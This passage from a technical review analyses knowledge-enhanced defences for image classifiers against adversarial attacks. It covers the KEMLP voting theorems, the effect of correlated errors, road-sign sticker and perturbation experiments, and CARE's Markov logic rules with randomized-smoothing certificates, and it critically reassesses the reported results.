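Another theorem gives a sufficient condition for beating the main model. It allows the detectors to differ from each other, with n of each kind. For each possible answer, and separately for clean and attacked pictures, it defines a combined truth rate:

γ = [ (main model's accuracy − ½) + (truth rates of the detectors that can vote for the answer) − (false rates of the detectors that can vote against it) ] / (n + 1)

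The vote beats the main model if the smaller γ of the two answers satisfies the following inequality on both clean and attacked pictures, where A is the main model's weighted robust accuracy:

γ > √[ (4 / (n + 1)) × log(1 / (1 − A)) ]

The proof replaces the weighted vote with a simpler one in which each detector gets one vote and the main model gets half a vote, which only breaks ties. The best possible weights are at least as accurate, so any guarantee for the simpler vote also holds for them. A standard bound on sums of independent votes then limits the simpler vote's error. When the inequality holds, this limit is lower than the main model's error.

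Suppose the main model is always right on clean pictures and always wrong on attacked ones, half the pictures are attacked, and every detector's truth rate exceeds its false rate by 0.8. The table shows γ on attacked pictures, where it is lowest. The last column gives the crude vote's actual accuracy when the truth rate is 0.9 and the false rate is 0.1.

| Detectors of each kind | Combined truth rate γ | Threshold | Condition met? | Actual accuracy |
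|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.18 | No | 90% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | No | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.50 | Yes | above 99.99% |

The condition requires at least seven detectors of each kind. A better main model raises this minimum because the vote has to beat a higher accuracy. If the main model were right on 80% of attacked pictures instead of none, the vote would need fifteen similar detectors of each kind.

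The road-sign pipeline has one rule of each kind per sign, so n is only 1 for a question such as "is this a stop sign?" Even perfect detectors would raise γ only to 0.25 in this example, far below the threshold of 1.18. With n = 1, the condition fails for any main model with weighted robust accuracy above about 4%. In the full twelve-way problem, the rules for other signs also help rule out wrong answers, but the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't explain the gains that Gürel and colleagues measured on road signs.

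The vote can still beat the main model when the condition isn't met, as the first row of the table shows. One good detector of each kind raises accuracy from 50% to 90% if their errors are independent and attacks don't affect them. This calculation explains gains in a small pipeline better than a theorem about large numbers of models does, but it depends just as much on independence.

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a later pipeline, which can return a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The proof assumes that the pipeline's reasoning step raises the probability of the correct answer on average, for both clean and attacked inputs. Under this assumption, the probability that the pipeline is at least as accurate as its main model approaches 1 exponentially as the number of test inputs grows. More test inputs therefore give more confidence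 in the comparison, but the theorem doesn't show that adding concept models reduces the error.

Adding models can weaken the guarantee. The combined quality score of a group of linked models is the product of their individual scores, so ten models that each score 0.9 have a combined score of only 0.35. Splitting the rules into small groups limits this loss. The rules for road signs, for example, are split into separate groups for shape, border colour and content.

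### What happens when models fail together

*When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) calls independence between classifiers "not very realistic", because they usually learn from the same data to predict the same thing. Concept models partly avoid this problem, since finding an octagon and reading a number are different tasks. But all 17 yes-or-no road-sign detectors have the same basic network design as the main model. An automatic step also cuts the sign out of its background before any of them processes it, so a bad cut could cause errors in all of them. The two octagon detectors are especially similar, since both use only the pixels of the sign's border and differ mainly in which errors their training penalises more.

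A small example shows how shared failures affect a vote. Suppose that on 90% of attacked pictures, each detector is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On the remaining 10%, the attack has damaged something that all the detectors rely on, and each is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each detector is right 83% of the time. The table compares a majority vote of these detectors with a vote of fully independent detectors with the same accuracy.

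| Number of detectors | Error with independent failures | Error with shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| 25 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

Adding detectors eventually corrects almost every mistake on the easier 90% of pictures, but it can't correct the mistakes on the other 10%. Aksu proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error approaches the probability that shared circumstances reduce each voter's accuracy to below one half. If shared circumstances never do that, correlation only slows the improvement.

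The average correlation between voters can roughly indicate how many independent voters a large group is equivalent to. At an average correlation of 0.1, Aksu calculates that the vote share of a thousand voters varies about as much as that of ten independent ones. In the example above, the correlation is 0.31, so even a large group is equivalent to about three independent voters at most. But *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. It also describes work going back to Ladha (1992) showing that negative correlation can improve a vote, because one voter's mistakes then tend to fall where others are right. Detectors with different weaknesses would therefore be more useful than extra copies of a good one.

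An attacker wants the detectors to fail together, and may be able to make them do so on every picture. If every picture in the example were like the difficult 10%, adding detectors would raise the vote's error from 80% with one detector to 94% with five and 99.96% with 25.

Shared errors are common even without an attacker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. A weighted vote beat the best model by only 0.41 percentage points. On the 2.5% of questions labelled "misleading", the best model was right 79% of the time and the vote was never right, partly because five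 of the models came from one family and made the same mistakes. The models in these studies all did the same task, so they probably share more errors than an octagon detector and a digit reader would. Still, the results show that having many voters does not remove the need to measure how often they fail together.

Shared errors are also hard to detect from the outputs alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that checks based on agreement fail when models consistently make the same mistake, because their outputs don't contradict each other. A concept pipeline has the same weakness if an attack produces wrong outputs that fit its rules.

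### Averages over a fixed attack

Even if the errors are independent, the theorems only describe average accuracy over a given collection of attacked pictures. Applying them requires measuring each model's truth and false rates on pictures produced by a particular attack. A different attack can change those rates, and the guarantee then has to be recalculated. If the new attack makes the false rates higher than the truth rates, adding concept models will make the answer worse.

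An average also gives no guarantee for any particular input. A pipeline with 99% weighted robust accuracy could still fail every time on one stop sign with one set of stickers, and an attacker who finds that combination can use it against every car that passes. Ruling this out requires a certificate for the individual input.

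## What did the road-sign experiments show?

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP with seven versions of the main model against 46 attacks and corruptions. Adding concept models raised accuracy in almost every test, often by more than 20 percentage points. But the attacks targeted the main model or a substitute for it, and none used the concept models' own gradients, so the results mostly show how well the concept models cope with attacks designed for a different network.

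### The signs and the detectors

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 types of sign. Gürel and colleagues used 12 common types that look different from each other. This gave them 14,880 training, 972 validation and 3,888 test pictures, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Their main model is GTSRB-CNN, a network design that Eykholt and colleagues had already attacked with stickers. The pipeline adds 18 concept models to this main model.

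| Concept models | Number | What they detect | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative border models | 8 | one border type each | border pixels |
| Permissive border models | 6 | a border that only one sign has | border pixels |
| Permissive content models | 3 | a blank circle or one of two arrows | outline of the content |
| Digit reader | 1 | 20, 50 or 120 | outline of the content |

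Each concept model receives a processed version of the picture. GrabCut, a 2004 algorithm that separates an object from its background, first finds the sign. For the border models, the pipeline then keeps only the border, and a small network tests whether it is, for example, octagonal. For the other four models, the pipeline keeps only the sign's content, and an edge operator traces the outline before a network detects arrows or digits.

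GrabCut and the edge operator, which are not neural networks, still extract the correct border and content from the attacked pictures that Gürel and colleagues show. But the extracted border still contains the attacker's changes to its pixels. Tracing an outline may remove more of the perturbation because it discards colour and shading, but only four of the 18 concept models benefit from this.

### What "white-box" means here

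A standard white-box attack on the pipeline would calculate how each pixel affects the final answer. Gürel and colleagues say they could not do this because some parts of the pipeline are not differentiable. GrabCut, for example, either keeps a pixel or drops it, so a tiny change in colour usually leaves the mask unchanged and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the pixel.

The experiments used three other attack settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker computes gradients through the main model and ignores the concept models. In the first black-box setting, the attacker trains a substitute that has the main model's design on standard training data, then attacks the substitute. In the second black-box setting, the attacker labels the training pictures with the whole pipeline, trains a single network to reproduce those labels (a technique called distillation), and attacks that network.

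The attacks include L-infinity perturbations at four budgets and five kinds of unforeseen attack at two strengths each. Running these 14 attacks in all three settings gives 42 tests. Stickers and three natural corruptions bring the total to 46.

The seven main models are one undefended network, four networks with adversarial training at budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels, and two with occlusion training. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) introduced occlusion training as a defence against attacks such as stickers. During training, an attacker places a small rectangle on the picture and optimises the pixels inside it, and the network learns to label the picture correctly anyway. Gürel and colleagues used rectangles of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels, which cover about 2% and 5% of the picture.

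### Stickers on 40 stop signs

For the sticker test, Gürel and colleagues digitally pasted stickers from Eykholt and colleagues onto 40 pictures of stop signs. The table gives the percentage of signs classified correctly.

| Main model | Clean, main model alone | Stickers, main model alone | Clean, with concept models | Stickers, with concept models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 5 | 100 | 87.5 |
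| Adversarial training, budget 4 | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8 | 97.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Adversarial training, budget 16 | 87.5 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Adversarial training, budget 32 | 62.5 | 32.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Occlusion training, 5 by 5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion training, 7 by 7 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |

With the undefended main model, the concept models raise the number of correct answers from 2 to 35. Adversarial training adds only one more, even though the main models alone score from 5% to 50%. The concept models therefore seem to account for most of the combined system's accuracy. But the better occlusion-trained network gets 36 signs right without them, and they add four.

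With only 40 signs, a score of 87.5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Stop signs are also a favourable case for this pipeline, because both of their rules depend on the border, while the stickers cover patches of the face. Stickers on a speed limit sign could cover the digits, which its permissive rule depends on, but Gürel and colleagues didn't test that.

Wu and colleagues treat results with digitally pasted stickers as a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks, because real stickers also have to work from different viewpoints. But that requirement may make little difference for these stickers. When Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, GTSRB-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of them.

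A greater limitation is that Eykholt and colleagues optimised their stickers against a single classifier. An attacker who knew about the octagon detectors could put stickers on the border instead. Newer work on other defences has a similar gap. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the number of correct classifications of a real Speed Limit 35 sign with printed stickers from 6 to 12 out of 16. Those stickers also came from attacks on fixed target models, not on the networks under test.

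### Changes to every pixel

The next table shows accuracy under white-box L-infinity attacks on the 3,888 test pictures. In each cell, the first percentage is for the main model alone and the second is for the pipeline.

| Main model | Clean | Budget 8 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.38 → 98.28 | 43.13 → 71.76 | 3.63 → 26.13 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8 | 93.72 → 96.79 | 71.76 → 81.58 | 13.01 → 30.61 |
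| Adversarial training, budget 16 | 84.54 → 94.68 | 71.89 → 85.55 | 19.55 → 32.61 |
| Adversarial training, budget 32 | 74.74 → 91.46 | 65.61 → 83.23 | 29.04 → 41.90 |
| Occlusion training, 7 by 7 | 97.27 → 97.22 | 9.75 → 63.40 | 0.67 → 31.04 |

At a budget of 8, the undefended network with concept models is 71.76% accurate, the same as a network with adversarial training at that budget. It is more accurate on clean pictures, at 98.28% compared with 93.72%. But this comparison favours the pipeline, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network and attacked only one of the pipeline's 19 models.

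The concept models slightly reduce the undefended network's clean accuracy, raising the number of mistakes on clean test pictures from 24 to 67. They improve clean accuracy for networks that lost some of it through adversarial training, because they correct many of those networks' ordinary mistakes. Combining concept models with adversarial training also gives the best results under attack, with 85.55% at a budget of 8 and 41.90% at 32.

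Large perturbations harm the concept models even when the attacker doesn't target those models. With the undefended main model, the pipeline makes about half as many mistakes as the main model alone at a perturbation budget of 8, but about three quarters as many at 32. When the main model is the 7 by 7 occlusion-trained network, it is almost always wrong at a budget of 32, and the pipeline still gets 69% of the pictures wrong.

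### Fog, snow and other distortions

The unforeseen attacks make larger, more structured changes. Kang and colleagues create the fog by optimising the parameters of an algorithm that normally draws random fog. For Gabor noise, they optimise properties such as the orientation of the stripes. The table shows white-box results at the higher of the two strengths, again for the main model alone and then the pipeline.

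| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training, budget 16 | Occlusion training, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 34.18 → 62.83 | 19.75 → 64.38 | 32.69 → 63.07 |
| Snow | 24.54 → 53.22 | 37.60 → 58.20 | 28.34 → 56.76 |
| JPEG | 27.01 → 63.40 | 34.23 → 70.40 | 11.29 → 61.78 |
| Gabor noise | 32.41 → 65.20 | 64.33 → 72.61 | 29.55 → 63.89 |
| Elastic | 24.31 → 52.37 | 32.28 → 50.28 | 32.74 → 57.51 |

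These results support the claim that concept models help against attacks not known in advance. Adversarial training against pixel changes makes the main model less accurate under the fog attack, but the pipeline's accuracy is over 60% with all three main models.

The gains are smaller for natural corruptions. Adding concept models to the undefended network raises accuracy from 57.61% to 72.43% under altered contrast, from 85.52% to 89.58% under altered brightness, and from 76.23% to 78.14% in ordinary fog. In the same fog, the network adversarially trained at a budget of 16 reaches only 66.80% with concept models, well below the undefended network's 76.23% without them.

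Gürel and colleagues tried 15 types of corruption but reported only the three that lowered the undefended network's accuracy by more than 10 points. A corruption that barely affected the main model but made GrabCut cut out the wrong area would therefore not appear in the results. The tables also don't list the concept models' accuracy separately, so readers can't tell which detectors failed.

### A second copy of the classifier does about as well

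If an attacker targets only the main model, a much simpler defence is to train a second copy and use its answers instead. The first black-box test by Gürel and colleagues shows roughly how well this would work, though they didn't propose it. In that test, an undefended classifier labels pictures made to fool a substitute with the same design and training data. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with the pipeline's accuracy under the white-box attack.

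| L-infinity budget | Main model, attacked directly | Pipeline, main model attacked directly | Ordinary classifier, substitute attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.31% | 85.39% | 85.16% |
| 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% | 67.98% |
| 16 | 13.50% | 48.89% | 47.56% |
| 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% | 25.69% |

The last two columns are very close. Across the ten white-box unforeseen attacks, the pipeline averages 68.2%, and the ordinary classifier averages 68.0% on the corresponding pictures made to attack its substitute. Most of the pipeline's improvement in the white-box tests could therefore come from using models that the attacker didn't target, whether or not those models detect concepts.

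A second copy may still be a worse defence in general, because an attacker who knew about both copies could attack them together, and a set of models that detect different things might be harder to fool. The black-box tests also provide some evidence that adding concept models helps. When the attacker targets the substitute at a budget of 8, the undefended main model has 67.98% accuracy alone and 79.53% with concept models. But an ordinary ensemble might produce a similar gain, and Gürel and colleagues didn't include one as a baseline.

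### The attack on a copy of the whole pipeline

The second black-box setting comes closest to an attack on every model, but it is weaker than the white-box attack on the main model alone. At a budget of 8, the pipeline with an undefended main model keeps 76.18% accuracy under the distillation attack, compared with 71.76% under the white-box attack. At a budget of 32, accuracy falls to 37.50% and 26.13%, respectively.

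How the attacker trains the copy probably explains much of this weakness. The copy learns from the pipeline's answers to ordinary training pictures, and most of those answers are the correct labels, so it can learn little about how the pipeline behaves when the main model and the octagon detectors disagree. An attack designed around those disagreements would have to include the concept models directly.

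Gürel and colleagues argue from the black-box results that the robustness doesn't come only from gradient masking. Gradient masking happens when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the model just as easy to fool by other means. A common warning sign is that black-box attacks work better than white-box ones, and here they work less well. This is good evidence that the main model's gradients are useful to the attacker. It is weak evidence about the concept models, because GrabCut and the edge operator block their gradients, and none of the three settings includes a way to get around that block.

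The pipeline is less accurate under attack than its main model in nine of 196 combinations of main model, attack and setting. All nine are in the black-box tests, and each loss is less than three percentage points. The largest is for the network with adversarial training at a budget of 16, which has 73.20% accuracy alone and 70.47% with concept models when the attacker targets a substitute at a budget of 32. The other losses also involve main models with strong adversarial training or occlusion training. If a main model withstands an attack better than the concept models do, the concept models' votes can replace correct answers with wrong ones.

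### The mixing ratio and the choice of signs

The results above also depend on the adversarial ratio (the share of training cases in which the main model's output is flipped), which Gürel and colleagues chose separately for different groups of attacks. They report that the pipeline still consistently outperformed the baselines when they fixed the ratio at 0.5. In their conference slides, they describe a significant improvement on more than 40 attacks.

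The tables may not show how much accuracy on clean pictures the defence loses at the setting used against the strongest attacks. For six of the seven main models, clean accuracy is the same to two decimal places in every table, whether the ratio was 0.2 or 0.8. For the seventh, the network with 5 by 5 occlusion training, it varies by only 0.04 points. By the formula for twelve classes, a main model that is perfect on clean pictures would have a weight of about 3.8 at the lower ratio and 1.0 at the higher one. Such a large change would probably alter the answers to at least a few clean pictures, so most of the clean figures may come from a single ratio.

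Choosing 12 distinctive signs, half of which have a unique border, also makes the pipeline's task easier. Gürel and colleagues wrote all 24 rules by hand. They say that covering all 43 types would take many more detailed detectors and rules, and that other applications would need domain experts to design their own. *CARE* (2022), a later pipeline for the same 12 signs, has 20 concept models and 58 rules.

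The pipeline also makes fewer independent checks than it has concept models. Twelve of the 18 models are in pairs that use the same pixels, such as the two octagon detectors, so a perturbation that fools one model in a pair has a good chance of fooling the other.

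## How does the method scale to hundreds of rules, and what does smoothing certify?

KEMLP's road-sign pipeline has 24 rules, each linking one concept to one sign. *CARE*, by Jiawei Zhang and colleagues, extends the approach to 1,590 rules about animals, some of which link broader categories to narrower ones. *CARE* also provides guarantees for individual pictures, which hold even if an attacker knows and targets every model in the pipeline.

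### Markov logic networks

CARE's rules form a Markov logic network, a kind of probability model that Richardson and Domingos (2006) described in *Markov logic networks*. In ordinary logic, a description of the world that breaks even one rule is impossible. In a Markov logic network it is only less likely, and the rule's weight determines how much less. The probability of a "world" x, meaning one complete assignment of true or false to every statement, is

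P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σ w_i n_i(x) )

Here w_i is the weight of rule i and n_i(x) is the number of times the rule holds in that world. For a single picture, each rule applies once, so n_i is 1 or 0. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a picture shows a dolphin, the only possible animals are pandas and dolphins, and an attacker has pushed the main model to 80% confidence in "panda". A concept model gives "furry" a probability of 10%. Two rules, "pandas are furry" and "dolphins are not furry", each have a weight of 3. CARE also gives each model's output a weight of log(z/(1 − z)), where z is the model's confidence, so without any rules, every statement would keep the probability its model gave it. Breaking a rule divides a world's score by e³, or about 20.

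| World | Score from the models | Broken rule | Score after the rules | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, furry | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | none | 0.080 | 0.27 |
| Panda, not furry | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | pandas are furry | 0.036 | 0.12 |
| Dolphin, furry | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | dolphins are not furry | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Dolphin, not furry | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | none | 0.180 | 0.61 |

The rules raise the probability of "dolphin" from 0.20 to 0.61, which corrects the main model's prediction. They also raise the probability of "furry" from 0.10 to 0.27, because a Markov logic network treats the concepts as uncertain too. KEMLP's simpler vote fixes the concept models' outputs and leaves only the final answer unknown.

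This example has four worlds, and each additional yes-or-no statement doubles that number. CARE's animal pipeline has 163 statements, of which 50 are about species, 85 about attributes and 28 about broader groups such as big cats. Even if exactly one species statement can be true, that leaves about 5 × 10³⁵ worlds to add up. Exact inference is #P-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for counting problems that hard.

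Some sets of rules allow a shortcut, though, and the animal rules appear to be one of them. Once the species is fixed, no rule connects one attribute to another, so each attribute can be summed separately. The broader groups form a tree, which is also easy to sum over. An exact calculation should therefore be feasible for the animal rules, and approximation matters more for more interconnected rules.

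### A graph network in place of exact inference

Zhang and colleagues approximate the probabilities with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information along the edges of a graph. Each node is a statement, and an edge joins two statements that appear in the same rule, such as "panda" and "furry". Each node's input is the relevant model's confidence multiplied by a learned list of 512 numbers. The network has two hidden layers and outputs a new probability for every statement. Its running time is proportional to the number of edges, so doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the running time instead of squaring the number of worlds to consider.

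Training alternates between updating the graph network and updating the rule weights. In the first step, the weights stay fixed and the graph network learns to approximate the Markov logic network's distribution. The approximation is imperfect because the graph network's output treats the statements as independent. It can give "panda" and "furry" each a probability, but it can't represent that the two tend to be true together.

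In the second step, the graph network stays fixed and the rule weights change. A rule's weight goes up if the rule holds more often in the graph network's outputs than the current weights predict. Computing that prediction exactly would require Z again, so Zhang and colleagues use a substitute called the pseudo-likelihood, which uses only the probability of each statement given the statements that share a rule with it.

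The first step also includes an ordinary supervised loss:

objective = (fit to the Markov logic network) − η × (error on the correct labels)

The label error is the sum of −log Q over all statements, where Q is the probability the graph network gives to the statement's correct value. Zhang and colleagues set η between 0.05 and 1.0, depending on the dataset and noise level. For the animals they used 0.2 with light noise and 0.6 with heavier noise, which required more guidance from the labels to keep accuracy up.

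This extra loss makes the results harder to interpret because it trains the graph network directly to name the animal from 163 confidence scores, regardless of the rules. When the pipeline classifies a new picture, only the graph network runs, and the rule weights aren't used directly. The network could therefore have learned useful patterns that aren't in the rules. The paper's ablations (tests that remove or replace one component at a time) don't include a version without the label loss.

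### How randomized smoothing works

CARE's guarantees come from randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the most common label has a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the smoothed answer:

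R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. In practice, researchers assume the worst case, in which every copy without the top label has the runner-up's label. The formula then becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The true shares are unknown, so the procedure estimates them by sampling. It guesses the top label from a small first batch of noisy copies, then uses a much larger second batch to find a lower bound on that label's share. Suppose σ is 1.0 and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a picture get the label "dolphin". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 98.65%, which gives a radius of 2.21.

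The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the picture, which a perturbation of length d moves by that distance. Cohen and colleagues show that the top label's share falls most when the boundary between the two labels is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. The share then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and for any other boundary it is at least this large. With σ = 1.0 and a share of 97.7%, a perturbation of length 2 reduces the share to 50% in this worst case.

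The proof holds for any function from pictures to labels. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states the same guarantee for a weighted average of several networks, and it also applies to a pipeline that combines a main model, a hundred concept models and a graph network. Each noisy copy of the picture goes through the whole pipeline, and smoothing uses only the final label. Some other pipelines certify each model separately and then combine the guarantees.

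Treating the pipeline as one classifier gives a guarantee that, unlike KEMLP's theorems, doesn't require the models to make independent errors and covers a specific picture instead of an average over attacked pictures.

But the formula doesn't use the rules either. A concept model can only increase the radius by making the pipeline's answers to randomly noised copies more consistent. CARE's certified accuracy therefore measures how well the pipeline recognises noisy pictures, and doesn't test the original idea that an attacker would struggle to fool all the models in a logically consistent way. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be any larger if these shares are all we know about a classifier, so a certificate that used the rules would need a different method.

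### How large the certified changes are

A certified radius depends on the noise and the number of copies. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on the top label's share is at most 99.93%, even if every copy gets the same label. This limits the radius to about 3.2σ, so certifying a radius of 2.0 requires σ above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues use 1.0, which typically shifts a colour value by about the full width of its 0-to-1 scale.

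The certified perturbations are much smaller than the noise. CARE's animal pictures have 224 by 224 pixels and about 150,000 colour values. A perturbation of length 2.0 spread evenly over these values changes each by 1.3 levels. A perturbation that changes each value by eight levels has a length of about 12.

The main reported radius for the road signs is 0.4. Turning a single black pixel white goes well beyond that, so a sticker that strongly changes even a small patch of a sign is far outside the guarantee. The certificate also doesn't cover the fog, snow or warping attacks on which KEMLP did well, unless the change fits within the radius.

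Two further limits come from the sampling. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this is unacceptable for security-critical uses, which need absolute guarantees. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could also use a perturbation just inside the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie. This wouldn't change the smoothed classifier's true answer, but it could often make the prediction procedure abstain.

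### Four tests

Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four tasks. All the certificates have 99.9% confidence.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Rules | Certified test inputs | Noisy copies of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 50 | 85 attributes, 28 broader groups | 1,590 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Words (Word50) | 50 | the letter in each of 5 positions | 1,050 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 12 | 20 shapes and contents | 58 | 486 | 100,000 |
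| PDF malware | 2 | 14 file features | 40 | 615 | 100,000 |

The animal rules come from existing data. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) lists attributes for each species, such as "brown" and "has a tail" for a fox. CARE turns these into 1,562 preventative rules, such as "if the animal is a fox, it is brown." The other 28 rules come from WordNet, a database of English words and their categories. For example, a big cat must be a lion, a tiger or another big cat in the set.

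Each word has five letters, and any three of them, with their positions, are enough to identify it. CARE therefore has preventative rules ("if the word is DREAM, the first letter is D") and permissive rules that infer the word from three or more letters.

The malware detector uses 3,514 yes-or-no features of a PDF file's structure, so it needs a different kind of noise. Each feature has a chance of getting a random value, and the radius is the number of features an attacker may change. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) provides this L0 guarantee.

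Zhang and colleagues mainly compared CARE with other smoothed classifiers. The simplest is a single network trained on noisy inputs. Another is a weighted ensemble of six networks, using the method from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020). A third is a multi-task network, which has several outputs and learns the concepts and the classes together. For all tasks except malware, they also tested adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, and "consistency" training, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same picture.

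The table shows certified accuracy in percent. Each entry is the best result over the noise levels that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Task and radius | Single network | Ensemble of six | Multi-task network | Best baseline | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, L2 2.0 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 61.8 |
| Words, L2 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Road signs, L2 0.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
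| PDF malware, L0 7 | 15.1 | 22.6 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

With 500 pictures, the standard error of each figure is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the very large gains for animals and words. The CARE figures are the best of three pipelines whose main models had different training, but picking the best makes little difference. The three animal pipelines score 59.2%, 61.0% and 61.8% at a radius of 2.0.

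On road signs, the task for which researchers designed this kind of defence, CARE's gain amounts to five pictures out of 486. At radii of 0.6 and 0.9, it only ties with the best baseline. When its main model has ordinary noise training, CARE is no better than the ensemble of six ordinary classifiers. Both have an average certified radius of 1.092 at the heaviest noise level and score 82.9% at a radius of 0.4.

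For malware, Zhang and colleagues describe an improvement from 22.6%, the ensemble's score, to 54.5% with CARE. The multi-task network in the same table reaches 53.8%, a difference of four files from CARE, so nearly all of the improvement is possible without any rules.

Even 54.5% is a weak result, because a program that labelled every file "malicious" would probably do slightly better. About 56% of the files in the full test set are malicious. If the 615 certified files have the same mix, that program would have a certified accuracy of about 56% at every radius, because an attacker can't change a constant answer. CARE does much better at small radii, with 85.5% at a radius of 3, but its guarantees at a radius of 7 have little practical value.

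### More networks, more labels or more knowledge?

CARE has many more networks than a single classifier, and it also uses extra training labels and rules. The baselines help separate the effects of these differences, though none does so completely.

Ensembles can increase the certified radius without extra labels. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, found that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member. Averaging the networks' outputs reduces random variation from one noisy copy of a picture to the next. When a picture is near the boundary between two labels, its noisy copies then get the same label more consistently, which increases its certified radius.

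On the animals, with ordinary noise training and σ = 1.0, adding CARE's concept models more than doubles the average certified radius, from 0.994 to 2.092. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, the concept models raised a single network's certified accuracy from 46.2% to 66.4%. Enlarging an ordinary ensemble from 3 to 30 networks in the same setting raised its certified accuracy only from 46.4% to 48.2%. The number of networks alone therefore doesn't explain CARE's improvement.

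The multi-task network uses the extra labels without adding networks. At σ = 1.0, it certifies 34.0% of the animals at a radius of 2.0, compared with 22.8% for the single network, but it is less accurate at a radius of 0 (51.6% compared with 59.6%). Because one network has to learn all the tasks, this baseline doesn't show what separate networks could do with the same labels.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of randomly chosen concept models. The next table shows certified accuracy on the animals at σ = 1.0. At a radius of 0, certification only requires showing that the correct label is the most common one among the noisy copies.

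| Concept models | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| 30 | 76.8% | 61.0% | 40.8% |
| 50 | 81.8% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| 70 | 86.0% | 76.4% | 57.8% |
| All | 87.0% | 78.2% | 61.0% |

CARE's accuracy keeps rising as concept models are added, unlike the ordinary ensemble's. Zhang and colleagues write that CARE beats the baselines with only 10 concept models, which is true at a radius of 0. At a radius of 2.0, however, it scores 29.2%, below the multi-task network's 34.0% and the best baseline's 36.0%. It's also unclear from this test whether the gains come from knowledge or capacity, because each concept model adds a network, a set of labels and more rules.

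The most direct test of the rules replaces the graph network with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of all the models' confidence scores for each species. The best version certifies 36.4% at a radius of 2.0, compared with 61.8% for CARE. Zhang and colleagues conclude that logical reasoning is necessary.

This result is open to doubt. For a main model with ordinary noise training, all 30 non-zero figures for the linear classifier, including the average radii, are the same as those for the multi-task network in the paper's main table. Two different methods would almost never produce identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. The two baselines therefore can't count as separate evidence.

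The linear classifier's reported accuracy is also surprisingly low. Its inputs include the main model's confidence scores, so it could match the main model by picking the class with the highest score. Yet at σ = 1.0 and a radius of 0, its accuracy is 51.6%, compared with 59.6% for the main model alone. A weighted sum should also benefit from the attributes, since it can add points to "panda" for every panda attribute that a concept model detects. Either the linear classifier was poorly trained or the figures are wrong.

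Even a reliable version of this test would not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of using a more flexible model. The graph network has hidden layers, so it can learn much more complicated patterns than a linear classifier, whether or not its edges represent true rules. A better comparison, which CARE's ablations do not include, would use a graph network of the same size with scrambled rules, or an ordinary neural network with the same inputs and label loss.

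### Attributes as a code for the species

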